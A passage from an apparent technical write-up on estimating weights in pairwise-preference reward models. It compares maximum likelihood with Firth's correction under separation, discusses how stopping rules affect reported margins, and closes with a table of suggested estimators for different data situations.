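On the remaining samples, maximum likelihood has less bias and less error than Firth's correction. Firth's estimates are low on these samples, but its high estimates on the discarded samples offset them. Comparing the methods only on the remaining samples excludes the cases the correction is meant to handle, even though both methods are tested on the same data.

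Keeping the number the software returns doesn't solve the problem either. If it returns a margin of L when A wins all five comparisons and −L when A loses all five, the average margin is again about 0.62 + 0.33L. Stopping gradient descent after 1,000 steps gives L = 6.9 and an average of 2.88, while stopping after 10,000 steps raises the average to 3.63.

A fair report should state how often the estimates are infinite and which stopping rule the software used. It should compare the methods on quantities that stay finite, such as preference probabilities and the true reward of the policy.

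Until someone runs such a test, the following choices are inferences from the theory and from other applications:

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| At least five comparisons per weight, pairs fixed in advance, and the size of margins matters | Firth's correction |
| Weights already known for many similar users | Normal prior fitted to those users |
| Fewer comparisons than weights | Ridge, or fewer features |
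| Accurate predictions matter more than unbiased weights, with enough data to tune | Tuned ridge |
| Some responses have hardly any comparisons | Pessimistic estimate around Firth's weights |
| Several annotators who each label many pairs | Empirical adjustment |
| Pairs chosen adaptively by a known rule | Bootstrap that reruns the rule |
| Hundreds of comparisons per weight and no separation | Maximum likelihood |
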